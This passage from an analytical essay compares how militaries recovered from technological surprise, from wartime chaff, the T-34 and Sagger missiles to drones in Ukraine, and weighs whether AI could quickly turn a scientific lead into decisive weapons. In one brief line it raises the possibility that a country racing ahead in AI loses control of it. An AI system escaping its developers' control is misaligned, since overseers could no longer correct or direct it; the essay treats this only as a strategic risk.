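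The Germans recovered by no longer trying to track single bombers. The chaff hid individual aircraft but showed the route of the whole formation, so controllers broadcast a running commentary on its course and left the pilots to find targets by eye. Single-seat day fighters without radar waited over the cities, where fires and searchlights lit up the bombers below them. Major Hajo Herrmann had tried this over Cologne three weeks before the Hamburg raid, so the quickest part of the recovery relied on a tactic the Luftwaffe had already tested.

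New equipment took longer. German scientists were already developing a radar called SN-2, whose longer wavelength made it almost immune to the British strips. The Luftwaffe began a crash programme to install it, and most night fighters had it by early 1944, about six months after Hamburg. *Attrition Over the Reich*, a chapter of Williamson Murray's history of the Luftwaffe, says the programme lagged because German bombers had priority. Meanwhile, front-line squadrons fitted cannon that fired upwards into the undersides of British bombers, most of which had no gunner there. In January 1944 the British lost 316 bombers, and on 30 March they lost 95 of the 795 they sent to Nuremberg.

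By then the British, in turn, did not understand what was hitting them. Intelligence officers refused to believe the few crews who reported fire from below. From November 1943 German fighters also carried receivers that homed in on the bombers' own radar, which the British went on using freely. The British learned how much this endangered their bombers largely by luck, when a lost German crew landed a fully equipped night fighter in Suffolk in July 1944. Within weeks they had longer strips of chaff that worked against the SN-2 radar.

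The British also kept introducing new measures. They began jamming the running commentary in late August 1943. In October, German speakers in England began giving the pilots false orders. When the Luftwaffe resorted to a forces' radio station, playing waltzes to send its fighters to Munich and jazz to send them to Berlin, the British jammed that too.

The British had prepared best for the loss of Oboe, a radio system that signalled to a bomber exactly when to release its bombs. In January 1944 German engineers learned how it worked from an aircraft they had shot down. Within a week they were jamming it, and the share of bombs on target fell from 90 per cent to under 25. The British had expected this and had a version on a much shorter wavelength ready. They kept sending the old signal as a decoy, which fooled the Germans for more than six months. A one-week recovery is very good, but it gained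 Germany almost nothing because its attacker already had the next version.

Germany had still won the contest at night by March 1944. But in the same months, American fighters with enough range to escort bombers deep into Germany destroyed the Luftwaffe's day fighter force. Recovering completely from one surprise therefore did not save Germany's air defence as a whole.

### Germany and the T-34 tank, 1941

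German troops met the T-34 within days of invading the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Their standard anti-tank gun could rarely penetrate its thick, sloped armour, so they fell back on weapons built for other purposes, above all the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which destroyed T-34s easily. This illustrates what Finkel means by technological diversity. It also helped the Germans a good deal that many Soviet crews had little training and most of the tanks had no radio.

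Because the Germans were advancing, they could examine many wrecked and abandoned T-34s. Tank Archives' *Germany and the T-34* (2021) describes a commission of officials and manufacturers that went to the front for this purpose on 18 November. German industry had almost finished a 20-ton tank, and some officials wanted to build it at once because it would be cheap, but those who wanted a 30-ton tank that could beat the T-34 prevailed. Their tank, the Panther, first fought at Kursk on 5 July 1943, two years after the Germans first encountered the T-34, and most of the 200 or so sent into battle were out of action within days. A longer gun for the existing Panzer IV had helped much sooner, reaching the front in the spring and summer of 1942.

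Asher's account of the recovery includes the heavier Tiger tank, but Germany ordered it before the invasion. According to Tank Archives, the manufacturer Henschel received its order on 28 May 1941, and the Germans had already chosen the tank's gun and armour thickness. The Panther programme also had a head start. Daimler-Benz's losing entry looked like a copy of the T-34 but used a suspension and a type of diesel engine that the company had already built into a smaller prototype. The recovery therefore took two years for an industry that had been designing replacements for its medium tanks since 1938, and would have taken longer from nothing.

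The new tanks were better than the T-34 in most respects, but there were too few of them. Germany built about 6,000 Panthers in the whole war, and Soviet factories built about twice as many T-34s in 1942 alone.

### Israel and Egyptian anti-tank missiles, 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Sagger missiles. A soldier uses a joystick to steer the Sagger, sending commands along a wire that unrolls behind the missile, and can hit a tank 3 kilometres away. The Israeli division near the canal began the war with about 290 tanks, and by the next morning about 110 were fit to fight. A second division counterattacked on 8 October but failed and lost dozens more tanks.

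Israeli intelligence knew about the Sagger and had described it to the army. But Israeli intelligence did not foresee how many Egypt would issue, or that infantry armed with them could hold ground against tanks attacking without infantry.

The response came mostly from tank crews and junior commanders. A Sagger takes about 25 seconds to fly its full range, and the soldier steering it has to watch both missile and target throughout. Tank units posted lookouts for launches, moved as soon as they saw one, and fired at the launch point to kill the operator or make him flinch. They also brought in artillery, mortars and infantry, which they had been fighting without. When Egypt's own tanks advanced on 14 October, the Israelis destroyed at least 200 of them with few losses, and the following night they began to cross the canal. Marcus finds this case particularly compelling and credits an informal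 army whose units acted on their own initiative.

A recovery time of about a week probably makes the new tactics look more effective than they were. On 14 October the Egyptians left their prepared missile positions and attacked in the open, which made them far easier to beat. Later studies also attributed only a minority of Israel's tank losses to guided missiles. Equipment designed to defeat the missiles' warheads took much longer. Israeli tanks first fought in 1982 with explosive armour, which disrupts the jet of metal from the warhead.

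An organisation can be very good at adapting and still do badly in the first hours. In the same war, the Soviet SA-6 anti-aircraft missile surprised the Israeli Air Force. Asher writes that the air force changed its methods of attack after the first losses and, with Israeli industry, had worked out the missile's guidance system by the end of the war. By then it had lost about a hundred aircraft. In *Ambidextrous Leadership in Military Aviation*, Dan (2025) compares that response with the air force's response to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and finds failures of leadership in the opening phase both times.

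### France, 1940

German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan in boats on 13 May 1940. Tanks followed the next day over a pontoon bridge and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the best Allied armies in Belgium. France had as many tanks as Germany, and many of them were better. The surprise was how the Germans used theirs, in whole divisions with radios and close air support. French commanders expected to have days to move reserves and write detailed orders, but the front had usually moved by the time an order arrived.

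Yet the French army did learn. General Maxime Weygand, who took command a week after Sedan, told his troops to hold villages and woods as separate strongpoints and to turn their field guns on the tanks. When the Germans attacked again on 5 June, 23 days after Sedan, they suffered heavy losses against this defence for the first few days. The French had taken about as long to adapt as the Luftwaffe, which needed the 24 days between the raids on Hamburg and Peenemünde.

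The two recovery times are almost the same, but France had lost the war in the meantime. Weygand had about 60 divisions left against more than 100 German ones, with hardly any reserves, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The bombers over Hamburg killed tens of thousands of civilians but did little harm to the night fighters and radar stations, so the Luftwaffe could take three and a half weeks to recover. Finkel's explanation, that the French army was too rigid, fits the first week of the campaign well, but after that the French mainly lacked troops.

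Recovery times also depend heavily on whether the defender can use what it already has:

| Surprise | First response that worked | New equipment in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| T-34 tank, June 1941 | Days: anti-aircraft guns | About a year: longer tank guns |
| Chaff, July 1943 | Three to four weeks: fighting by eye | About six months: SN-2 radar |
| Anti-tank missiles, October 1973 | About a week: lookouts and artillery | Almost nine years: explosive armour |

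Recovery times vary similarly in the naval cases that the U.S. Naval Institute compares with Finkel's. In August 1942 a Japanese squadron sank four Allied cruisers in a night battle off Savo Island, near Guadalcanal. The American ships already had adequate radar and guns, and after about ninety days of hard training they fought the Japanese at night on much more even terms. Against German submarines, the US Navy needed more escort ships, new weapons and a better organisation, and it did not put one command in charge of the campaign until May 1943, almost a year and a half after entering the war.

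### Drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best current evidence of how fast two well-matched sides can adapt. In June 2025 the British government, which was arranging to produce Ukrainian designs, said that drone technology there was evolving every six weeks on average. Many of these changes are small, such as a new radio frequency or a software update. The figure also measures how often somebody changes a drone, not how long it takes to get a countermeasure to most of the army.

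Changes that need new hardware have been much slower. Early in 2024, Russian troops began flying drones controlled through a trailing glass fibre many kilometres long, so jamming has no effect on them. By the following winter, they were using large numbers of these drones against Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region. Ukrainian manufacturers did not produce comparable drones in quantity until 2025, so even copying the weapon took about a year.

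Stopping it has taken longer still. Soldiers shoot at the drones with shotguns, and Ukraine hangs nets over the roads behind the front. In February 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that crews were covering 12 kilometres of road a day, up from 5 in January, and should cover 4,000 by the end of the year. At 12 kilometres a day, that takes eleven months. A net is an effect-based defence because it catches a drone however the pilot steers it. The nets required no new science, and the delay came from having to put up so many of them.

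In January 2026 Russia was fitting attack drones with terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which let pilots steer the drones deep inside Ukraine over a link that is very hard to jam. Ukraine appealed to SpaceX, and in early February the company restricted the service in Ukraine to registered terminals. This cut off the drones, as well as Russian units that had been using smuggled terminals for communications. The recovery took only weeks, the quickest of early 2026, because Russia's new weapon relied on a system that an American company could switch off.

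Attackers can adapt just as quickly. The *Financial Times* reported that Ukraine intercepted 37 per cent of Russian ballistic missiles in August 2025 but only 6 per cent in September, apparently because Russia had modified the missiles to swerve in the last seconds of flight. Monthly rates also vary with the targets and with how many interceptors Ukraine has left, so the modification may not explain the whole drop.

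Neither army has gained a decisive lead from any of this. Conditions in Ukraine favour adaptation about as much as any war could. Each side recovers the other's wreckage every day, buys many of the same commercial parts, and has engineers who studied the same subjects. Most new devices first appear in small numbers on one part of the front, which is close to the small doses of the unknown that Wildavsky thought a society needs to stay in practice at coping with it.

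### From an army to a whole country

Finkel's successful armies had similar advantages. They had territory to fall back on, or at least factories and bases that the new weapon did not threaten. They had weeks or months to respond, and captured equipment to take apart. They also already knew most of the science behind the weapon that surprised them. After German engineers examined the magnetron from the bomber that crashed near Rotterdam, Göring said he had hoped that "even if we were behind we could be in the same race". Germany was still in the same race in that field, but a defender that is decades behind might capture a weapon and understand little of it.

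A weapon that disarms the defender on its first use leaves no time for any of this. On 5 June 1967 Israel destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of them on the ground and within a few hours, and Egypt had lost the Sinai peninsula by the end of the week. Egypt eventually recovered. The Soviet Union replaced the aircraft, and Egypt spent six years building concrete shelters and the missile defences that surprised Israel's pilots in 1973. It had that time because Israel stopped at the Suez Canal and a powerful ally paid for the losses. A country cannot count on either if its attacker means to conquer it or if its population is dying of an engineered disease.

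The attacker can also use the first surprise to prepare the next. On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers in which Israel had hidden explosives blew up in Lebanon and Syria, wounding nearly 3,000 people, many of them members of the armed group Hezbollah. Hezbollah understood at once what had happened, but its walkie-talkies exploded the next day, and within ten days of the first explosions Israel had killed the group's leader. Hezbollah's recovery time hardly mattered, because the attacks came faster than any organisation could replace its communications.

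A defender does not begin to recover from an attack it has not noticed. During the Second World War, the Allies read much of the traffic that Germany enciphered with its Enigma machines. The German navy investigated several times when its submarine losses looked suspicious, and each time concluded that the cipher was secure. Although it never discovered the break, it added a fourth rotor to the submarines' machines in February 1942, which shut the Allies out for about ten months. A rival that found a way to break a modern cipher would have every reason to hide it as carefully as the Allies did, and even excellent cryptographers on the victim's side might see nothing to respond to. Changing ciphers routinely, without waiting for evidence of a break, is one of the few measures that help.

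Advocates of adaptation can reply that a defender can prepare for a first attack without knowing what weapon will be used. Matania (2025) proposes this kind of planning for the Israeli Air Force in *October 7th*. He starts with a loss of function, in which an attack keeps the air force from using its full strength for at least several hours, and looks for unknown scenarios that would have the same result. A planner can then ask who gives orders if headquarters cannot communicate, or where aircraft land if the main runways are unusable. The answers are useful whether the attack involves missiles, sabotage or something nobody has thought of.

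Dispersal and reserves work in the same way, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of their value. Suppose a new weapon destroys 5 per cent of the defender's remaining forces every day until a countermeasure arrives. If that takes 24 days, the defender is left with 0.95<sup>24</sup>, or about 29 per cent, of its forces. Starting with twice the forces would leave it with 58 per cent of the original number, and so would cutting the recovery time to ten or eleven days. When losses are slow, larger reserves can therefore substitute for faster development of a countermeasure, and vice versa.

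Against a single attack, the size of the reserve matters much less than whether the weapon can reach it. If a weapon destroys 90 per cent of everything within its reach on the first day, a defender whose forces are all exposed has 10 per cent of them left. Doubling those forces beforehand would leave it with 20 per cent of the original total. Keeping the same total but moving 30 per cent out of reach would leave it with 37 per cent.

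A defender can't easily know what will keep a reserve out of reach of a weapon nobody has identified. Distance protects aircraft from bombs, but not computers that all run the same software or soldiers who all caught the same symptomless infection before they were separated. Against those dangers, the reserve has to be different from the main force as well as separate from it. Herrmann's day fighters could fight despite the chaff because they carried no radar, and the Ukrainian power companies restored electricity in 2015 because their crews could still work the switches by hand. A defender can maintain much of this variety without a forecast, by keeping older radios, crews who can navigate without satellites, and staff who work in isolation from the rest. It still has to guess which differences will matter, and each one costs money and makes training and supply harder.

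## From a scientific lead to a usable weapon

The size of the reserve a defender needs depends partly on how often its rival can field new weapons. Even a rival whose science is decades ahead may lack equally advanced weapons, because most discoveries require laboratory work, manufacturing and training before they can be used in combat.

Planners most fear a wonder weapon, RAND's term for a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many weaknesses in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not strike back through cyberspace. (This was US Senate testimony based on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.) A country hit by such a strike would still have its missiles.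 Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* uses "wonder weapon" more broadly, for a capability that could also disable command systems and outperform any enemy system. Nobody can prepare for a weapon defined as beating everything, so the narrower example is more useful for planning.

Few weapons have decided a war on their own. Centimetric radar helped drive the U-boats from the main convoy routes, but Germany fought on for two more years. The atomic bomb came much closer to doing so in 1945.

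### The steps after a discovery

After a discovery, somebody has to design a weapon, test it, produce it in quantity, train people to use it and deliver it to the forces. Then a government must be confident enough in it to attack.

The atomic bomb took six and a half years to go from a published discovery to use, and for the last two of those years the project was shorter of fissile material than of ideas. Of the roughly $1.9 billion the United States spent on the bomb through 1945, about 84 per cent went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium and plutonium, and about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. The Los Alamos scientists were waiting for enough uranium to build the uranium bomb, and they were so sure it would work that they never tested it before Hiroshima.

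Los Alamos had planned to build a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another, as in the uranium bomb. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first samples made in a reactor and found that they gave off so many neutrons that such a bomb would have blown itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Los Alamos had to switch to a much harder design. Some physicists had suspected the problem, but nobody could know how bad it was until a reactor had produced the material.

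DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from the same laboratory, imagines AI that beats people at nearly all the scientific work one can do on a computer. Ideas, software, simulation and analysis would be abundant, but experiments, well-supported conclusions and people with the authority to act on them would still be scarce. DeBardeleben accepts that such an AI would also be better at choosing experiments and checking results, but argues that no amount of reasoning can supply a measurement that nobody has made.

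Applied to weapons, the division looks roughly like this:

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculation, software, the search for candidates | Measuring new materials and effects |
| Testing | Simulation, choice of experiments, analysis | Making specimens, using scarce instruments and test ranges |
| Production | Factory design and scheduling | Buildings, machine tools, materials |
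| Training | Simulators and teaching | Practice by whole units with real equipment |
| Fielding | Planning, software updates | Transport and installation |
| Confidence to attack | War games and analysis | Trials against the enemy's real systems |

Where a computer can check the answer, AI can go from idea to tested result without waiting for anything physical. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems in mathematics and computer science and published 722 manuscripts of results in October 2026. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Other fields will speed up to the extent that they can automate their checks, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) also argues.

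Materials are a harder case. DeBardeleben gives an example in which AI agents look for a material that can survive an extreme environment. The agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to 40. The laboratory chooses six to make and has enough instrument time to measure two.

Scientists are also wary of letting AI near experiments they cannot repeat. Some of those interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) design fuel capsules for experiments in which a team may get only ten attempts. One said that people were more comfortable trusting another person with data that important. That reluctance may fade as models improve, but better models will not give teams more attempts.

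Military procurement is slower than physics requires. Major American weapon programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor. One cause is that programmes start before their technology is ready, as did 18 of the 40 that entered a special fast track between 2018 and 2025. GAO contrasts this with leading companies, which develop products in stages and finish quickly. The US Navy was once much faster. It began developing the Polaris missile in 1956 and sent the first submarine carrying it, with a new warhead, on patrol in 1960. A rival in a hurry could therefore save years by organising itself better, even without help from AI.

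### The case for fast conversion

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief that a scientific lead can quickly be turned into weapons the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents expect AI to speed up AI research, so that a small lead keeps growing, and expect the leader then to build weapons that can cheaply disarm any rival. One proponent, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

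AI may be able to do this just by choosing experiments better, without replacing them. To put invented odds on the materials example, suppose that ten of the 10,000 compositions would work. A laboratory that measured two at random would have a 0.2 per cent chance of finding one that works. If simulation narrowed the list to forty, including five of the ten, measuring two of those at random would have a 24 per cent chance. The laboratory would be about 120 times as likely to succeed with the same instrument time.

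Simulation can also replace some tests. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, and relies on computer models and smaller experiments to check that its warheads still work. The models are trustworthy largely because designers can compare them with more than a thousand earlier explosions. Weapons based on new physics would surprise a defender most, but simulation would help an attacker least in developing them because there would be no earlier tests to compare the models with.

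The case also depends on factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work, using US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. If the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. At one doubling a year, a two-year head start would mean about four times the production.

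That factor of four is probably too high for a state that is arming. Tanks and drones do not make more machines, so every weapon the state builds slows its growth. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, so a two-year lead would be worth a factor of 2.3. He also expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, because there are so few robots and machine tools at the start. If that doubling took four years, a two-year lead would initially be worth a factor of only about 1.4. The advantage would later become very large if the follower did nothing.

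Robots may not be necessary at first for rapid growth in production. *The industrial explosion* argues that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years just by directing human workers. Single industries have grown this fast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) put the growth of American fighter production in the Second World War at 2.8-fold a year, or tenfold in a little over two years. Fighter factories could take workers and metal from carmakers, but a whole economy has no other economy to draw on. A military build-up is more like the growth of a single industry, so a determined state might increase production of a few kinds of weapon tenfold even if the claim about total output is wrong.

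Aerospace weapons could also become much cheaper without any progress in robotics if AI did most of the design work, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Software needs no factory, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) names cyberspace as a place where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The American government already takes this possibility seriously. Binder notes that it temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release because it was so good at hacking.

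### The case for slow conversion

A state that wanted an army of robots would soon run into ordinary industrial limits. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The world's current output of precision gearboxes for robot joints would be enough for about 500,000 a year. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They think production could plausibly reach five to ten million robots a year by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly soared at the end of 2027. They assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots, so their estimates don't refute Binder's, which also start slowly.

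Even familiar weapons can take years to replace. During the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors in five weeks, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). Lockheed Martin had delivered about 620 of the newest version in 2025. The Pentagon signed a $4.76 billion contract to speed up production, but Park (2026), in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, still expects missile stocks to take several years to recover. One cause is that Western missile makers long relied on a handful of companies for solid rocket motors (Hoffmann 2026, *Slow Burn*), though several start-ups have entered the business since 2022. None of these delays had to do with science, and they hurt a defender that needs interceptors at least as much as an attacker that needs missiles.

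#### On the battlefield

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that even a fielded weapon would give its owner easy victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he considers an AI that makes better decisions than people and one that makes them faster.

A competent enemy limits the benefit of better decisions by avoiding predictable behaviour. Even a goalkeeper who knows everything about penalties lets many in if the other side varies its shots. Weisiger thinks a military AI would also have blind spots, especially at first, and that enemies would look for them. On the ground, troops who disperse, hide and give up territory to gain time are very hard to break through. An AI could find the easiest route through their defences, but that route could still be difficult.

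Speed matters more, and Weisiger accepts that fast drone swarms could overwhelm local defences. But he points to Ukraine, where each new drone has led to new jammers and nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so its owner has to keep replacing it, and the rate of resupply limits what the AI can do.

He expects the largest gains in cyberattacks, but points out that an AI has no reliable way into computers with no outside connection. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010, still got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB stick, and wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. But the attack took years of preparation and probably needed somebody to carry the program in, so isolation had at least made it much harder.

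Weisiger's argument is convincing for a rival a few years ahead, but less so for a weapon whose principle the defender does not know. He also observes that superior force did not let the United States impose its preferred government on Afghanistan or Iraq. That would be little reassurance to a country whose rival only wanted to disarm it.

#### How large a lead is enough, and how long it lasts

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether a small lead in AI could be decisive. If AI improves in many steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15, but not one at step 29. Military strength also depends on having many of the main weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software. A country might therefore need a lead big enough to produce new kinds of weapon, and its competitors have ways to stop the lead from growing that large.

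Competitors could steal the leading model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, and only level five would keep out a determined and well-funded state. Competitors can also train their own models on the leading model's answers, or sabotage its data centres.

Stealing a rival's AI model could keep a defender from falling far behind. Suppose the model lets the rival work at ten times the old pace, and the defender steals it after six months. By then the rival has done five years' work at the old pace and the defender has done half a year's, so the rival leads by four and a half years. If the defender has enough computers to run the stolen model as widely, both sides then work at the faster pace, and the defender can cover those four and a half years in less than six months. The rival will have moved on in the meantime, so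 the defender will still be behind, but only by months.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of this is conclusive. AI might help companies secure their models, and each improvement might lead to the next so quickly that thieves could not keep up. They reply to the second possibility that a country developing AI that fast might lose control of it and so have no advantage to use. That may be true, but losing control of the AI would not make anyone safer.

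#### Enough confidence to attack

In Kreps and colleagues' collection on the AI race, the political scientist James Fearon argues that no government could be sure a disarming strike would work, because it could never test one in the real world. If a strike had to disable ten separate targets, and each attempt independently had a 99 per cent chance of success, all ten would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. If each attempt had a 95 per cent chance, that figure falls to about 60 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate for each target was at least 99 per cent, an attacker would need about 300 consecutive successful trials.

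Nobody could try a cyberattack on an enemy's real networks 300 times without the enemy noticing. But the owner of a new sensor could follow a rival's submarines in peacetime and count how often the sensor lost them. American submarines secretly trailed Soviet ones for weeks at a time during the Cold War. Fearon's argument is therefore weaker for finding targets than for destroying them all at once.

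Governments have also gone to war without much confidence that they would win. Weisiger describes Hitler's 1940 attack through the Ardennes as a tremendous gamble that could have failed if French and British generals had reacted more quickly. A rival's doubts about its new weapon therefore protect a country only if the rival's leaders are cautious.

### How long the defender is exposed

A rival with several new ideas can field them one after another. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (2026) models how a new move can upset a contest, and notes that competitors may settle into a steady state in which they keep producing moves and countermoves. In such a contest, the share of time for which the defender has no answer to the latest weapon is

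exposure = recovery time ÷ interval between new weapons

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. The figures that follow are invented. Suppose the defender needs eight months to design a countermeasure and four to produce it, and the attacker fields a new weapon every 24 months. The defender is then exposed half the time. If AI cuts the attacker's interval to six months, the defender never catches up. If the defender has comparable AI and can design its countermeasure in one month, production still takes four.

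| Situation | Recovery time | Interval | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has AI | 12 months | 24 months | 50% |
| Only the attacker has AI | 12 months | 6 months | 100% |
| Both have AI | 5 months | 6 months | 83% |
| Both have AI, but production slows the attacker | 5 months | 12 months | 42% |

Slow production does not help a defender without AI. If the attacker needs 12 months for each weapon and the defender needs 12 months for each countermeasure, exposure is still 100 per cent. If both sides have AI and production is slow, the defender does slightly better than before either had AI.

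If AI eventually made designing both weapons and countermeasures almost instant, only production times would matter. If the countermeasure took four months to produce and the weapon took 12, exposure would be 33 per cent. A defender with good AI should therefore look for countermeasures that are quicker to make than the weapons they defeat. Chaff was one example, since metal strips are much easier to produce than radar sets.

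New weapons would not arrive on a fixed schedule. If they arrived at random with the same average intervals, some periods of exposure would overlap, so the four figures in the table would be 39, 86, 57 and 34 per cent, but their ranking would not change.

With a 12-month recovery and a six-month interval, the defender also faces an average of two unanswered weapons at once and needs two teams working on them. With only one team, it would fall further behind each year. The calculation leaves out how much damage each weapon does. Being exposed 42 per cent of the time may be bearable against a better drone, but not against a true wonder weapon, which would be decisive after one successful use.

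### Build-up and warning

Some weapons are dangerous only in large numbers or as part of a large system, such as a robot army or a network of undersea sensors. Their owners have to build factories, buy materials and train people, and outsiders may notice. Based on Denain and Rivière's figures, making ten million humanoid robots a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. A defender that recognises what it sees can start on a countermeasure before the first attack. If recovery took five months and the defender did not need to examine the weapon first, six months' warning would eliminate the exposure.

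Weapons can be made in large numbers without large factories. Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops, and world production of drones that pilots fly through an on-board camera has since passed two million a year. A large weapons programme can also look civilian. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in what appeared to be a drug industry. Western governments did not grasp its scale until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

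Codebreaking methods and hostile programs spread as information, and a contagious virus can do its harm from a small quantity, so defenders may see no build-up of such weapons. Production times also favour the attacker, who can copy a hostile program with almost no effort, while the defender has to install the repair on every vulnerable machine. In March 2017 Microsoft released a repair for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry program used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the repair. AI that could write such repairs in minutes would not have helped those owners much.

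Mitre cautions that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, though he adds that technology is lowering the practical barriers. Whoever made a contagious virus would need only a little of it, because it copies itself, while the defender would need vaccine for whole populations. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genome, but because of testing and production, nobody outside a trial could get it until December.

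## Finding the weapon before the rival does

A defender can gain time against a new weapon by discovering it first. It can then add the weapon to its list of threats and start on a countermeasure before any attack, rather than after examining the wreckage from one. The United States founded an agency for this purpose, now called DARPA, in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. As Langan Riekhof and Lin point out, nobody had thought this impossible. Americans were shocked because a country they considered backward had done it first. The United States could probably have launched a satellite a year earlier. In September 1956 one of its Army rockets climbed to about 1,100 kilometres with a dummy final stage, and with a live final stage it might have put a small satellite into orbit. But the government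 had given the job to a Navy rocket that was not ready.

In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), whose staff came to describe its mission as preventing technological surprise and creating it for others. One of its first projects tested a possible missile shield. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had suggested that nuclear explosions above the atmosphere would trap electrons in the Earth's magnetic field, perhaps enough to disable incoming missiles. Nobody could calculate the effect with confidence, so in August and September 1958 a force of nine ships and about 4,500 people set off three small nuclear explosions high above the South Atlantic. The electrons formed a belt around the Earth, as Christofilos had predicted. But the belt was too weak to stop a missile and faded within weeks, which showed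 the Pentagon that such a shield would not work for either side.

### The AI Factory for Defense Science

Generous and colleagues propose that the American nuclear weapons laboratories test thousands of ideas by computer. Their "AI Factory for Defense Science" would be a computing centre where AI agents look for new weapons and for weaknesses in existing ones. The researchers guess that adversaries already use such systems, or soon will, to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs every week in important military technologies. "Candidates" would be a better word than "breakthroughs", since most of the output would presumably be worthless.

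Generous and colleagues argue that the only way to learn what an AI search for new weapons can find is to try one. While people did all the research, American scientists could judge from their own progress what foreign scientists might achieve, because both had the same mathematics and similar limits on talent and time. But AI agents can combine ideas that no group of people would have brought together. Generous and colleagues cite a study by Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, which found that important discoveries in materials came much later, in some cases by more than a decade, when the researchers who held the necessary ideas were several acquaintances apart. Agents that have read the literature of every field do not depend on acquaintances to bring those ideas together.

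Even where answers are easy to check, as their argument requires, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. If 10,000 independent attempts find nothing, the defender can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. A rival that makes a million attempts could still expect as many as 300 successes. An empty search is therefore reassuring only against a rival that makes about as many attempts, with models of about the same ability.

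A defender can learn more from the same search effort by dividing it between two teams that do not talk to each other, because the overlap in their findings helps estimate how many weaknesses both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses in a system, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of all the weaknesses in the system, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are still unfound. If both teams use the same AI model, they will tend to miss the same weaknesses, and the estimate will be too low.

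Generous and colleagues want a separate organisation within the laboratories to develop these methods, free of the usual procedures but close to the weapons programmes. They hope it will give some warning in the short period between the creation of powerful AI and its spread to other countries. Mitre likewise wants the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to have enough computing power to experiment.

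### Scanning and red teams

Studying what rivals are doing is less expensive. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend continuously scanning papers, patents and commercial activity, though it is hard to pick out the few developments that matter. They also recommend red teams, groups that play the adversary. On a technology red team, scientists and engineers would ask what they would build with the rival's resources and constraints, and would prototype some of it.

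A red team might have anticipated DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek's engineers got around their shortage of advanced chips by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had. Programmers had known this technique for decades but neglected it while computing power kept getting cheaper. A red team told to build a leading model without the best chips would have had good reason to try it.

Red teams fail when their members know too little about the rival and assume it would act as they would. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, describes an exercise that tried to avoid this. The center trained an AI agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, then had it play China against members of Congress. This training should at least make the agent behave less like an American, but learning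 from past operations probably makes it better at repeating old methods than at inventing new ones.

### HAWK

The best recent example of a friendly search comes from cryptography. HAWK is a method of making digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. Léo Ducas and others designed it (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026) to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most signatures now in use. By the summer of 2026, experts had been reviewing HAWK for two years, and it was one of nine candidates left in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

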